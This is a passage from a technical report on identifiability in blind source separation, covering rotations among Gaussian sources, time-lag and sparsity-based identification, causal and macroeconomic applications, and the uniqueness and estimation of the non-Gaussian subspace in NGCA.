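The rotation has no effect on the Laplace source. Its read-out direction must be perpendicular to both Gaussian columns, and the rotation doesn't change the plane they span, so the direction remains (0, 0, 1). We can also recover the combined Gaussian contribution to each observation. If X = (5, −2, 1), then L = 1, and subtracting (1, 1, 1) leaves (4, −3, 0). This vector is the same in both descriptions, but the source values differ. They are G₁ = 1.33 and G₂ = −0.75 in the original description, and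 0.41 and −1.47 after the rotation.

The same holds in any square, noiseless mixture, where two valid sets of unit-variance sources differ only by a rotation among the Gaussian ones, apart from order and signs. The data therefore determine the span of the Gaussian columns and the covariance BBᵀ, but not the individual columns, their lengths, the angles between them or the number of zeros they contain. Gaussian factors of the non-Gaussian sources add no further ambiguity, because moving one out would require an additional Gaussian source, and the mixture would no longer be square.

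Measurement noise weakens these results. If the noise is Gaussian with an unknown covariance Ψ, the Gaussian part of the data has covariance BBᵀ + Ψ, and we can determine only this sum, provided the non-Gaussian sources are Gaussian-free. In the example, adding independent noise of variance 1 to each coordinate raises the Gaussian variances to 10, 17 and 1. The Gaussian part now fills all three dimensions, and the plane spanned by the two Gaussian columns is no longer identifiable. A researcher who knows Ψ can subtract it. Ψ can also be recovered if the noise is known to be uncorrelated with equal variance in every coordinate, and there are fewer Gaussian sources than coordinates, because the noise variance is then the smallest eigenvalue of the Gaussian covariance.

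Further processing of the same data cannot determine the rotation. Weiss (2026), in *Distributed Blind Source Separation from Compressed Mixtures*, proves a general version of this for sensors that compress their measurements before sending them. If two mixing matrices give the data the same distribution, they also give the compressed data the same distribution, as long as the compression rule does not depend on the mixing matrix. To choose among the rotations, we need either a richer kind of data or an assumption about B.

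### Correlations over time

So far the order of the observations has played no role. In a time series it can matter, because the value of a source at one moment may be correlated with its value at the next. The autocovariance of a source at lag τ is the covariance between its values τ steps apart. If different sources are uncorrelated at every lag, then

E[X_t X_{t+τ}ᵀ] = AΛ_τAᵀ,

where Λ_τ is a diagonal matrix containing the autocovariances of the sources. At lag zero, with unit variances, this is the familiar Σ = AAᵀ. Each further lag adds an equation that a rotated mixing matrix may fail to satisfy.

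Take two Gaussian sources that follow first-order autoregressions, meaning that each value is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus fresh independent noise. Let the multiples be 0.9 and 0.5, and scale both sources to unit variance. The autocovariances at lags 1, 2 and 3 are then 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 for one source and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.13 for the other. If we rotate the sources by θ, the new pair is uncorrelated at any single moment, but the covariance between the first new source now and the second one step later is

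(0.5 − 0.9) sin θ cos θ = −0.2 sin 2θ.

At 45 degrees this covariance is −0.2. It is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the rotation just swaps the sources or flips their signs. So the angle is identifiable even though both sources are exactly Gaussian. If the multiple were 0.9 for both sources, the covariance would be zero at every angle and every lag, and the rotation could not be identified.

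Anderson, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Vector Analysis*, give the general condition, which they credit to earlier work. Let R_j be the covariance matrix of source j across all the time points. The sources are unidentifiable if and only if two of them are Gaussian and have proportional matrices R_j. For stationary sources with unit variance, this means equal autocovariances at every lag. The condition also covers sources that are uncorrelated over time but change in variance. If one Gaussian source becomes more variable halfway through the recording and another does not, their covariance matrices are not proportional, and we can separate them. Gaussian sources that are uncorrelated over time and have constant variance stay mixed with one another.

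The oldest method of this kind, AMUSE, whitens the data and computes the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix at one chosen lag. In the example with multiples 0.9 and 0.5, the eigenvalues at lag 1 are 0.9 and 0.5, and the eigenvectors give the missing angle. Miettinen, Illner and colleagues (2014), in *Separation of uncorrelated stationary time series using autocovariance matrices*, point out that AMUSE needs distinct eigenvalues at the chosen lag, and that a researcher cannot know beforehand whether a lag meets this condition. They illustrate the model with three autoregressive series, whose coefficients imply the following autocorrelations.

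| Series, with its autoregressive coefficients | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.09 on the last two values | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| −0.99 on the third-last value | 0 | 0 | −0.99 |
| 0.3 on the second-last value | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

At lag 1 the lower two series have the same autocorrelation, so AMUSE cannot separate them with that lag, but it could with lag 2 or lag 3. A later method, SOBI, avoids having to choose one lag by looking for a single rotation that makes the covariance matrices at several lags as nearly diagonal as possible. It still cannot separate sources whose autocovariances are the same at all the lags it uses, and *Determining the signal dimension in second order source separation* (2018) treats such sources as groups that SOBI recovers only as a whole. A better algorithm would not help because, according to *Identifiability in Blind Source Separation through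 Stabilizer Shrinkage* (2026), the choice of statistics determines what is identifiable, and the algorithm mainly affects the accuracy of the estimates.

The tutorial *Blind Source Separation* (2016) warns that when sources have unequal but similar autocovariances, separation is possible in theory but unreliable in practice. With multiples of 0.90 and 0.89, for example, the lag-1 covariance that reveals a 45-degree rotation shrinks from 0.2 to 0.005, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a short recording.

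Identifying A relies on the sources being uncorrelated with each other at every lag and having different autocovariances. We can test much of this assumption on data. The matrices AΛ_τAᵀ must be symmetric, and after whitening they must share their eigenvectors across lags. With a single lag we can check only the symmetry, because every symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors. We can also check whether the autocovariances of the recovered series differ. Weiss notes that sensor noise doesn't harm identifiability if its covariance is known. But careless preprocessing can destroy the information needed to identify A. If we keep only the sign of each measurement, A is no longer identifiable, because multiplying one of its rows by a positive number leaves every sign unchanged.

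Correlations between related datasets can take the place of correlation over time. Anderson and colleagues study several datasets, such as brain scans of different people, in which each dataset has its own mixing matrix and a source in one may be correlated with its counterpart in another. Suppose two datasets each contain two Gaussian sources with no correlation over time. If the correlation between counterparts is 0.8 for one source and 0.3 for the other, both sources are identifiable. If the two correlations have the same absolute value, the sources can still be rotated into each other.

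### Sparse mixing matrices

Without a time order or a second dataset, we have to make assumptions about the mixing matrix. In the three-dimensional example, the original Gaussian columns have two non-zero entries in total, and the rotated ones have four. In *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity*, Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use this difference by choosing the matrix with the fewest non-zero entries among all square matrices A with AAᵀ = Σ. This criterion uses only the covariance, so it doesn't matter whether the sources are Gaussian.

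The theorem requires three assumptions about the supports of the true matrix's columns. A column's support is the set of coordinates where it is non-zero.

- The supports of any two columns differ in at least two coordinates. Ng and colleagues call this structural variability.
- Reordering the rows and columns can make the matrix lower triangular, with only zeros above the diagonal.
- The covariance satisfies no equations other than those that the pattern of zeros forces on it. This condition, called faithfulness, holds with probability one if the non-zero entries come from a continuous distribution.

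Under these assumptions, the sparsest solution among matrices that can be made triangular is the true mixing matrix, up to the order and signs of its columns.

A two-coordinate example shows why the supports must differ in at least two places. The supports of the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1) differ only in the second coordinate. The columns (1.41, 0.71) and (0, 0.71) give the same covariance and also have three non-zero entries, so counting zeros cannot distinguish the two pairs. Ng and colleagues prove that whenever structural variability fails, some solution that is at least as sparse differs from the true matrix in this way, so the condition is necessary for their criterion to work. It is weaker than the conditions in an earlier paper by Zheng and colleagues, which rule out one column's support lying inside another's.

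The three-dimensional example has such nested supports, since the only non-zero coordinate of (3, 0, 0) is also non-zero in (1, 1, 1), but it still meets the newer assumptions. The full matrix has five non-zero entries and becomes triangular when X₃ is listed first. Its covariance matrix has the rows (10, 1, 1), (1, 17, 1) and (1, 1, 1). No other matrix with five or fewer non-zero entries produces this covariance, apart from changes in the order and sign of the columns, so sparsity fixes the angle between the Gaussian sources. It also recovers the Laplace column without using that source's non-Gaussianity.

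The pattern of zeros has a consequence that we can check in data. In the example it forces

Σ₁₂Σ₃₃ = Σ₁₃Σ₂₃,

and both sides do equal 1. If a large sample clearly violated this equation, we could reject the pattern. If the equation holds, however, the rotated matrix with seven non-zero entries still explains the data just as well, because it has the same covariance. Data can thus refute a particular sparse pattern, but the decision to prefer the sparsest matrix remains an assumption. Some zeros are also available for free. Every 3 × 3 covariance matrix equals TTᵀ for some triangular matrix T with three zeros, even if the true mixing matrix has none. Only the fourth zero in the example says anything about the data. Moreover, sparsity depends on the coordinates. If we rotated the observed data before the analysis, the true matrix would generally become dense.

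Ng and colleagues tested their methods on simulated mixtures of ten sources. Finding the sparsest matrix exactly is computationally hard, so they replaced the count of non-zero entries with a smooth penalty and ran the optimisation from several starting points. When all ten sources were Gaussian, their methods recovered them much better than FastICA, a standard algorithm that relies on non-Gaussianity. Their methods also did better than a version run on mixing matrices that violated the assumptions on the supports and the triangular form. In another experiment, with 1,000 samples, they varied the share of Gaussian sources from zero to 100 per cent and drew the rest from exponential distributions. As the Gaussian share rose, the accuracy of the sparse method stayed fairly stable, while that of FastICA fell.

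These simulations confirm the theorem for mixtures constructed to satisfy its assumptions. They don't show how often real mixtures satisfy those assumptions, and Ng and colleagues list the lack of real-world applications and of a finite-sample analysis as limitations. FastICA could still perform well when there were few Gaussian sources, so they suggest combining the two approaches. One could take the non-Gaussian columns from ICA and use sparsity only to choose the rotation of the Gaussian block.

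### Causal order

Zeros in a mixing matrix can also come from a causal model. In a linear acyclic model, each observed variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own independent noise term, and no variable influences itself, directly or indirectly. This is an ICA model in which the noise terms are the sources. Each noise term's mixing column lists the total effect of its variable on every variable, with zeros where there is no effect. If at most one noise term is Gaussian, the mixing matrix is identifiable up to the order and scale of its columns, and Forré shows that acyclicity determines those too. If all noise terms are Gaussian, several causal graphs may fit equally well.

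Hoyer, Hyvärinen and colleagues (2008), in *Causal discovery of linear acyclic models with arbitrary distributions*, worked out the case where some noise terms are Gaussian and others are not. They call two graphs distribution-equivalent if every model on one graph has a counterpart on the other that produces the same distribution of the observed variables. They prove that each equivalence class corresponds to one pattern, a graph in which some edges have arrows and others do not. This pattern can contain more arrows than the one derived from conditional independences alone.

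A chain of three variables shows how the arrows relate to the rotation. Let

X₁ = E₁

X₂ = X₁ + E₂

X₃ = X₂ + E₃,

where E₁ and E₂ are standard Gaussians and E₃ is non-Gaussian. The Gaussian columns are (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the non-Gaussian column is (0, 0, 1). Rotating the Gaussian columns by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 1.41, 1.41) and (−0.71, 0, 0). These columns belong to another acyclic model, in which X₂ causes X₁ with weight 0.5 and X₃ with weight 1. The distribution therefore leaves the direction between X₁ and X₂ open. The arrow from X₂ to X₃ is the same in both models, because the column of E₃ shows that a disturbance to X₃ has no effect on X₂.

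Acyclicity leaves only two of the infinitely many rotations, apart from changes of order and sign. At any other angle, both Gaussian sources would affect both X₁ and X₂, which is impossible in an acyclic model. To choose between the two remaining graphs, we need an experiment or outside knowledge, for instance that X₁ happened before X₂. If E₁ were non-Gaussian instead of E₃, we could determine the direction of both arrows. The non-Gaussian column (1, 1, 1) would show that X₁ influences X₂. With that arrow fixed, the other could not be reversed, because that would make X₁ and X₃ independent, and they are correlated.

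The key assumptions are acyclicity and the independence of the noise terms, which excludes hidden common causes. We can test some of their consequences with data. In the chain, X₁ and X₃ must be independent given X₂, and the estimated noise terms must be independent. But observational data cannot distinguish between members of the same equivalence class.

Researchers sometimes assume the complete causal order of the variables. This gives a triangular mixing matrix with q(q−1)/2 zeros, one for each unknown angle, and for Gaussian data it fixes the rotation completely. Such data cannot be used to test the assumption, because every covariance matrix has a triangular factor for every order of the variables. Sparser graphs are easier to identify. Ng and colleagues show that a mixing matrix satisfies structural variability and the triangular condition exactly when a corresponding causal graph is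 the only member of its equivalence class, meaning that none of its arrows are ambiguous. The correspondence relates the covariance of the ICA model to the inverse covariance of the causal model.

### Economic models with several Gaussian shocks

Macroeconomists face the same rotation when they try to separate the causes of economic fluctuations. A vector autoregression predicts variables such as output, inflation and interest rates from their own past values. The prediction errors are mixtures of structural shocks, such as a change in monetary policy or a jump in the oil price. The mixing matrix gives the immediate effect of each shock on each variable. Economists can estimate this matrix by ICA if they assume that the shocks are independent and non-Gaussian, but some shocks may be Gaussian.

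Maxand (2020), in *Identification of independent structural shocks in the presence of multiple Gaussian components*, argued that this rotation matters less than it seems, because economists are often interested in only one or two shocks. As in any square mixture, the Gaussian shocks can rotate among themselves without changing the columns of the non-Gaussian shocks. An economist who wants the effect of a non-Gaussian monetary shock can therefore leave the rest of the system unidentified.

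In a 2017 working-paper version, Maxand applied this to a four-variable model of oil prices, output, consumer prices and interest rates, with quarterly data from 1980 to mid-2002. Normality tests on the four estimated shocks rejected a Gaussian distribution for two of them, with p-values below 0.01. The p-values for the other two were 0.53 and 0.97. A separate test of the number of Gaussian shocks also indicated two. Statistics alone cannot label the shocks, so Maxand compared the estimated effects of the two non-Gaussian shocks with earlier studies and labelled them as oil price and monetary policy shocks.

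Extending the data to the end of 2007 made the number of Gaussian shocks less clear. One shock's p-value fell from 0.53 to 0.099, which would leave only one Gaussian shock at a 10 per cent threshold. The separate test was still consistent with two. The estimated effects of the oil price and monetary shocks were very similar in both periods, as expected if their columns do not depend on how the remaining shocks rotate.

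Junare (2026), in *Two Gaussians, Too Many*, examined how economists can tell whether a model has this problem. Many studies test the prediction errors for normality and proceed if the test rejects it. This check is unsound because, by Cramér's theorem, a prediction error that contains even one non-Gaussian shock is itself non-Gaussian. Junare simulated models with one non-Gaussian and two Gaussian shocks. A joint normality test on the three error series rejected normality in at least 99 per cent of the samples, as it did for models with fewer Gaussian shocks. A stricter rule requires each error series to fail a normality test separately. This rule wrongly accepted more of the unidentified samples as sample size grew, from 19 per cent with 150 observations to 53 per cent with 500.

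The same simulations show how partial identification affects confidence intervals. With 500 observations, nominal 90 per cent intervals contained the true effects of the non-Gaussian shock 82 to 84 per cent of the time, but those of the two Gaussian shocks only 39 to 78 per cent of the time. Average coverage across all entries of the matrix fell from 69 per cent with 150 observations to 62 per cent with 500. The intervals narrowed as the sample grew, but the estimates did not converge to the true columns.

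Junare tests the estimates of the mixing matrix instead of the prediction errors. The procedure resamples the data many times and re-estimates the matrix each time. If at most one shock is Gaussian, the new estimates follow an approximately normal distribution around the original one. With two Gaussian shocks, the likelihood is flat along their rotation, so the estimates spread out along it and are no longer normally distributed. The test can use only a few of the new estimates (21 for 500 observations under one of Junare's rules), because with too many it would detect small, harmless deviations from normality. Testing each entry of the matrix separately also indicates which columns are affected. In the simulations, these were the columns of the two Gaussian shocks.

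Junare then applied the test to a published three-variable model of financial uncertainty, macroeconomic uncertainty and real activity, and did not find a failure of identification at the 5 per cent level. This does not prove that at most one shock is Gaussian, since a test may miss a shock that is close to Gaussian. The approach relies on the shocks' independence and non-Gaussianity to identify them. Researchers can use data to test for non-Gaussianity and detect some violations of independence, but not to determine which rotation of the Gaussian shocks is the true one.

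For those shocks, economists need theory or outside measurements. They may assume that a shock has no immediate effect on some variable, or use an external series that is related to only one of the shocks. They may also make the weaker assumption that certain effects have known signs, which usually leaves a range of angles. In the three-dimensional example, suppose one Gaussian source must raise both X₁ and X₂, while the other must lower X₁ and raise X₂. Every rotation between 0 and 90 degrees meets this requirement and fits the data equally well.

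## The non-Gaussian subspace when its signals depend on each other

The theorems so far assume that the non-Gaussian sources are independent of one another, but real signals often aren't. For example, two share prices that both swing widely in a crisis are dependent, even if their movements are uncorrelated. Non-Gaussian component analysis (NGCA) requires only that the non-Gaussian signals, taken together, are independent of the Gaussian part.

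The name comes from Blanchard, Kawanabe and colleagues' *In Search of Non-Gaussian Components of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (2006). They treat independent Gaussian variation as uninteresting and look for whatever remains, without specifying what makes a direction interesting. They don't assume that the Gaussian part is small, so it may vary as much as the signal does.

The formal definition used here follows Theis, Kawanabe and Müller (2011), in *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction*. Let X have p coordinates with finite variances. An n-decomposition of X is an equation

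X = A_N S_N + A_G S_G,

where S_N has n coordinates, S_G is a Gaussian vector with the other p − n, S_N and S_G are independent, and the columns of A_N and A_G together form an invertible matrix. The columns of A_N span the signal subspace of the decomposition, and those of A_G span its Gaussian subspace. The coordinates of S_N may depend on each other in any way.

### Why single columns lose their meaning

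For any invertible n × n matrix M,

A_N S_N = (A_N M)(M⁻¹S_N).

The same rewriting is possible in ICA, but the new signals M⁻¹S_N are usually dependent, which ICA doesn't allow. NGCA has no condition that excludes them, so any basis of the signal subspace can serve as the mixing columns.

Take a standard Gaussian Z and a random sign ε, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of Z. The two signals are Z and εZ. They are uncorrelated, because E[εZ²] = E[ε]E[Z²] = 0, but they always have the same absolute value, so they are dependent. We add an independent standard Gaussian G and observe

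X₁ = Z + G

X₂ = εZ

X₃ = G.

In this description the signals have mixing columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). We can also use the signals (Z + εZ)/√2 and (Z − εZ)/√2, with columns (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). If ε = 1, the first of these equals √2 Z and the second is zero. If ε = −1, the first is zero and the second equals √2 Z. The same data can therefore be described as two signals that are always active or as two signals of which only one is active at a time. Both pairs are dependent, so we cannot use independence to choose between them.

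If we require the signals to be uncorrelated with unit variance, M has to be orthogonal. As Radojicic and Nordhausen (2020) point out in *Non-Gaussian component analysis*, a rotation then remains undetermined in both the signal part and the Gaussian part. Among Gaussian sources, no property of the source values can favour one angle. Rotating the signals Z and εZ by 45 degrees, however, moves their joint distribution from the two diagonals to the two axes. A rule that favours signals with many zeros would select the rotated pair, and the data would support that choice, but NGCA doesn't include such a rule.

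Sometimes the signal subspace divides into smaller identifiable pieces. Theis, in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, calls a random vector irreducible if no change of basis splits it into two independent parts. Every random vector with finite covariance consists of irreducible, mutually independent blocks and a Gaussian part. Theis proves that this division is unique, apart from the order of blocks of equal size and an invertible transformation inside each block and inside the Gaussian part. For instance, if we added an independent Laplace source to Z and εZ, the data would determine its column up to scale, but only the plane spanned by the other two columns. Forré describes the freedom inside a block as the counterpart of the rotation among Gaussian sources.

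Standard ICA algorithms still return individual columns for such data. Theis ran three ICA algorithms on 100 mixtures of a two-dimensional block and a single source. None recovered the original mixing matrix in any run, although JADE and Extended Infomax did separate the block from the single source.

### When the subspaces are unique

Even the subspaces are ambiguous if the signal contains a Gaussian coordinate that belongs in the Gaussian part. For example, the Laplace source L from earlier has the mixing column (1, 1, 1), and the two Gaussian sources G₁ and G₂ have the columns (3, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). The natural choice is n = 1, with L as the only signal.

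If a researcher chooses n = 2 instead, the second signal has to be Gaussian. It could be G₁, which makes the signal subspace the plane through (1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0), or G₂, which gives the plane through (1, 1, 1) and (0, 4, 0), or any rotated combination of the two. These planes share only the line spanned by the Laplace column. The Gaussian subspace, now a line, also changes with the choice.

Theis, Kawanabe and Müller prove that uniqueness can fail only in this way. The essential dimension of X is the smallest n for which an n-decomposition exists. For any n-decomposition with n smaller than p, the following statements are equivalent.

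- The decomposition is minimal, meaning that n is the essential dimension.
- No change of basis in the signal subspace produces a coordinate that is Gaussian and independent of the other signal coordinates.
- Every other n-decomposition of X has the same signal subspace and the same Gaussian subspace.

The case n = p is an exception because the signal subspace is then the whole space, which is unique whether or not the decomposition is minimal. In an earlier conference paper, *Uniqueness of non-gaussian subspace analysis*, Theis and Kawanabe stated the condition as a requirement that the Gaussian subspace have the largest possible dimension.

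A minimal decomposition always exists, so every random vector X with finite variances has a well-defined essential dimension. This dimension is zero exactly when X is Gaussian, and it is p when X consists of p independent Laplace variables. The non-Gaussian subspace of X is the signal subspace of a minimal decomposition. If the signals are independent and non-Gaussian, this subspace is the span of the non-Gaussian mixing columns.

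Removing Gaussian coordinates can leave Gaussian factors in the sources. For example, a random sign plus Gaussian noise has a Gaussian factor, but its essential dimension is one because a single non-Gaussian variable has no Gaussian coordinate to remove. Measurement noise can therefore remain in the signal. Blanchard and colleagues start from a signal plus Gaussian noise that may affect every coordinate. They divide the noise into a component inside the signal's subspace and a second component independent of the first. Only the second belongs to the Gaussian part of the decomposition. The uniqueness theorem thus determines the signal's subspace but not the signal's noise-free values.

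### The differential equation behind the theorem

The Laplace example shows why a non-minimal decomposition isn't unique. It is harder to prove that the subspaces are unique when the signal has no independent Gaussian coordinate left. The proof uses the recognisable effect that Gaussian directions have on the characteristic function.

For a Gaussian variable with unit variance and mean zero, log φ(t) = −t²/2, so the second derivative of log φ is −1 everywhere. Conversely, if the second derivative is −1 everywhere, the variable is Gaussian with unit variance. Theis and colleagues write this condition without the logarithm, as

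φφ″ − (φ′)² + φ² = 0,

which also makes sense at points where φ is zero. They use a matrix version for several variables.

The proof is shorter to describe with logarithms. Suppose the data are white, so that the signal subspace and the Gaussian subspace of each decomposition are perpendicular. Let K(t) be the matrix of second derivatives of log φ_X at a point t near the origin. Because the signal and the Gaussian part are independent, log φ_X is the sum of one function for each. The Gaussian function is −½ times the squared length of the part of t that lies in the Gaussian subspace. Every vector g in that subspace therefore satisfies

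K(t)g = −g

for all t near the origin.

Suppose there is a second decomposition with a different Gaussian subspace of the same dimension. Some vector h in this new subspace lies outside the old one, so h = s + g, where g is in the old Gaussian subspace and s is a non-zero vector in the old signal subspace. Both h and g satisfy the equation. Subtracting the equation for g from the equation for h gives K(t)s = −s.

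With s scaled to unit length, this equation means that log φ_X has second derivative −1 along s and that its mixed derivatives between s and any perpendicular direction are zero. The coordinate of the data along s is therefore Gaussian and independent of the perpendicular coordinates. But s lies in the signal subspace, where we assumed that no such coordinate exists. So the two Gaussian subspaces are equal, and the signal subspaces, which are perpendicular to them, are equal too.

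The argument relies on whitening and second derivatives, so unlike the theorem on columns it needs finite variances.

### Gaussian projections inside the signal

The subspaces are unique if no projection of the signal is Gaussian. Theis and colleagues warn against replacing the theorem's condition with this simpler one, because some signals have a Gaussian projection and still have unique subspaces.

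Z and εZ are such a pair. Each is Gaussian, since changing the sign of a standard Gaussian at random doesn't alter its distribution. They are not jointly Gaussian, because Z + εZ is zero half the time. The projection Z cos θ + εZ sin θ has unit variance and excess kurtosis 3 sin² 2θ, which is zero along the two axes and rises to 3 at 45 degrees.

Neither Z nor εZ can be moved to the Gaussian part. The projection w₁Z + w₂εZ equals (w₁ + w₂)Z or (w₁ − w₂)Z with equal probability, and it is Gaussian only if these two have the same variance. One of the weights must then be zero, so any Gaussian coordinate of the signal is a multiple of Z or of εZ. To remove Z, we would need a second coordinate independent of it. That coordinate would have to be uncorrelated with Z and therefore a multiple of εZ, which is not independent of Z because |εZ| = |Z|. The same reasoning applies to εZ, so the essential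 dimension of the pair is two.

In the mixture above, all three observed coordinates are exactly Gaussian, with variances 2, 1 and 1, although two of the three dimensions belong to the signal. A method that set aside every direction with a Gaussian projection would treat both signals as noise. For a general read-out direction w,

w·X = w₁Z + w₂εZ + (w₁ + w₃)G,

which by Cramér's theorem is Gaussian exactly when w₁ or w₂ is zero. The Gaussian read-outs therefore fill two planes. For independent sources they always form a single linear subspace, perpendicular to the non-Gaussian columns. Here only the multiples of (0, 0, 1), the line where the two planes meet, are perpendicular to the non-Gaussian subspace.

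The earlier conclusion that a direction with an exactly Gaussian projection cannot be a non-Gaussian mixing column therefore relies on the signals being independent. In this example the projection of the data onto (1, 0, 0) is Gaussian even though (1, 0, 0) lies in the non-Gaussian subspace, so a Gaussian histogram along one direction doesn't prove that the direction carries no signal.

Some authors adopt the simpler condition anyway. Radojicic and Nordhausen define the signal so that none of its projections is normal, which excludes data built from Z and εZ from their model. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis using Entropy Methods* (2018) also makes an assumption about each one-dimensional projection of the signal, because it aims to recover the whole subspace from samples. A signal can be far from Gaussian overall while one of its directions is almost impossible to distinguish from noise.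 The assumption is reasonable for an algorithm but isn't necessary for exact identifiability.

### The index space

Blanchard and colleagues describe the model through its density instead of its mixing columns. If X has a density, they write it as

p(x) = g(Tx) φ_Γ(x),

where T is a matrix with n rows, φ_Γ is a Gaussian density with mean zero and covariance Γ, and g is an unknown function. The density is thus a Gaussian density multiplied by a correction that depends on only n projections of x.

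For example, let L be a Laplace source and G a Gaussian one, both with unit variance, and let X₁ = L + G and X₂ = G. Then L = X₁ − X₂, and the density is the Laplace density at x₁ − x₂ times the Gaussian density at x₂. To put it in the required form, we multiply and divide by a standard Gaussian density at x₁ − x₂. This gives T = (1, −1) and

g(s) = √π exp(s²/2 − √2 |s|),

with a Γ equal to the covariance matrix of X, which has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1).

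The data don't determine g, T or Γ. We could double T and adjust g, or move a Gaussian function of Tx from g to φ_Γ, without changing the density. If n is the essential dimension, every such choice gives the same kernel of T, the set of vectors x with Tx = 0. This kernel is the Gaussian subspace. In the example, it consists of the multiples of (1, 1), the mixing column of G.

The index space is the set of all vectors perpendicular to the Gaussian subspace, and the rows of T span it. These are exactly the read-out directions that cancel the Gaussian part. The definition doesn't require a density, so it also applies to the mixture of Z, εZ and G, which has no density because its points all lie on the two planes X₂ = ±(X₁ − X₃).

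The covariance matrix Σ of the data connects the index space to the non-Gaussian subspace. Write C_N and C_G for the covariance matrices of S_N and S_G. Then

Σ = A_N C_N A_Nᵀ + A_G C_G A_Gᵀ.

If w is in the index space, then A_Gᵀw = 0, so Σw = A_N C_N A_Nᵀw, which is a combination of the columns of A_N. Σ therefore maps the index space into the non-Gaussian subspace. Both spaces have dimension n, so if Σ is invertible, it maps the index space onto the whole non-Gaussian subspace, and Σ⁻¹ maps that subspace back. *Estimation of the Signal Subspace Without Estimation of the Inverse Covariance Matrix* (Panov, 2010) proves this relation for a signal with added Gaussian noise.

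In the mixture of Z, εZ and G, the covariance matrix has the rows (2, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Its inverse has the rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 2). The inverse maps (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, −1) and leaves (0, 1, 0) unchanged, so the two spaces are different planes that meet at 45 degrees.

| | Non-Gaussian subspace | Index space |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0) |
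| Perpendicular to | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1), the column of G |
| Projecting the data onto the first basis vector | X₁ = Z + G | X₁ − X₃ = Z |
| Adding the first basis vector to the data | Raises the first signal by 1 and leaves G alone | Raises the first signal by 2 and lowers G by 1 |

We measure signals along directions in the index space and change them by moving the data along directions in the non-Gaussian subspace. To measure Z without interference from G, we need the read-out direction (1, 0, −1). To change only the first signal, we have to move the data along (1, 0, 0). If we choose other columns in the non-Gaussian subspace, the matching read-outs in the index space also change. For the two signals that take turns, the read-outs are (0.71, 0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71, −0.71).

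The two spaces coincide when the data are white, because Σ is then the identity. They also coincide when the signal is embedded in Gaussian noise that is uncorrelated and equally strong in all coordinates, even if the signal has a much larger variance. This is because the inverse of the noise covariance Γ, when it exists, maps the non-Gaussian subspace onto the same index space as Σ⁻¹ does. To see why, note that Σ is the sum of Γ and the signal's covariance, and that multiplying any vector by the signal's covariance gives a vector in the non-Gaussian subspace. So if Γw lies in that subspace, Σw does too. Panov is therefore mistaken in saying that the relation fails for the noise covariance. In practice, we can convert between the two spaces without knowing the noise covariance.

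The terminology is inconsistent. Blanchard and colleagues use "non-Gaussian subspace" for what this report calls the index space, while *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Log-Density Gradient Estimation* (Sasaki, Niu and Sugiyama, 2016) calls it the "non-Gaussian index space". Many methods whiten the data first and find a single subspace J in the whitened coordinates. In the original coordinates, Σ^(1/2)J is the non-Gaussian subspace and Σ^(−1/2)J is the index space. The method of Sasaki and colleagues returns the index space. In the three-dimensional example, a user who mistook it for the span of the mixing columns would get a plane that is off by 45 degrees.

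## How the non-Gaussian subspace is found from data

The methods below start from N observations of X, and most of them first whiten the data with the sample covariance. In whitened coordinates, the non-Gaussian subspace and the index space are the same subspace, J. The user usually has to specify its dimension n. From here on, x is a whitened observation with p coordinates and mean zero.

### Vectors from Stein's identity

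For a standard Gaussian variable Z and any smooth function h that does not grow too quickly, Stein's identity states that

E[Z h(Z)] = E[h′(Z)].

The identity follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of the Gaussian density φ(z) is −zφ(z). For a non-Gaussian variable, the two sides differ for some h. For example, if h(z) = z³, the left side is the fourth moment and the right side is three times the variance. If the variable has unit variance, the difference is the excess kurtosis.

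Blanchard and colleagues built the original NGCA algorithm on a version of this identity for several variables. For a smooth function h of the whole vector x, let

β(h) = E[x h(x) − ∇h(x)],

where ∇h is the vector of partial derivatives. This vector always lies in J. To see why, rotate the coordinates so that the first n span J and the rest span the Gaussian part. Each Gaussian coordinate x_k is independent of all the others, so we can hold the others fixed and apply Stein's identity to h as a function of x_k alone. This gives E[x_k h(x)] = E[∂h/∂x_k], and the kth entry of β(h) is zero. Only entries inside J can differ from zero. The argument does not require the signals to be independent of each other.

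Suppose the first coordinate is a Laplace source and the others are Gaussian, and take h(x) = (w·x)³ for a vector w of length one. The gradient of h is 3(w·x)²w, and its expectation is 3w because w·x has unit variance. The fourth moment of the Laplace source is 6, so the first entry of E[x h(x)] is

6w₁³ + 3w₁(1 − w₁²) = 3w₁ + 3w₁³.

Subtracting 3w₁ leaves 3w₁³. All the other entries are zero, so β(h) points along the Laplace source for every w with w₁ ≠ 0.

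One such function would be enough if the expectations were exact, but when they are estimated from samples, the accuracy depends heavily on the choice of w. In ten dimensions, a vector w with equal weight on every coordinate has w₁ = 0.32, and β(h) has length 0.09. With 1,000 observations, the sampling error is typically about 0.4 long even if the whitening is exact, so the estimated vector could point in almost any direction. If w lies along the Laplace source, β(h) has length 3 and the error outside J is about 0.9, so the estimated vector is off by roughly 17 degrees.

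Blanchard and colleagues use FastICA to look for good values of w. For functions of the form h(x) = f(w·x), estimating β(h) and rescaling it to length one is one step of that algorithm. They start from a random w, repeat the step ten times and keep the last β(h) without rescaling it. With several independent sources and a cubic f, the entry of β(h) for source j is its excess kurtosis times w_j³, so each step cubes the ratio between the weights of two Laplace sources. A ratio of 1.5 becomes 3.4 after one step and 38 after two. Too many steps could therefore do harm, because if every run ended at the same source, the vectors would not span J. Blanchard and colleagues mention this risk but did not see it in their experiments.

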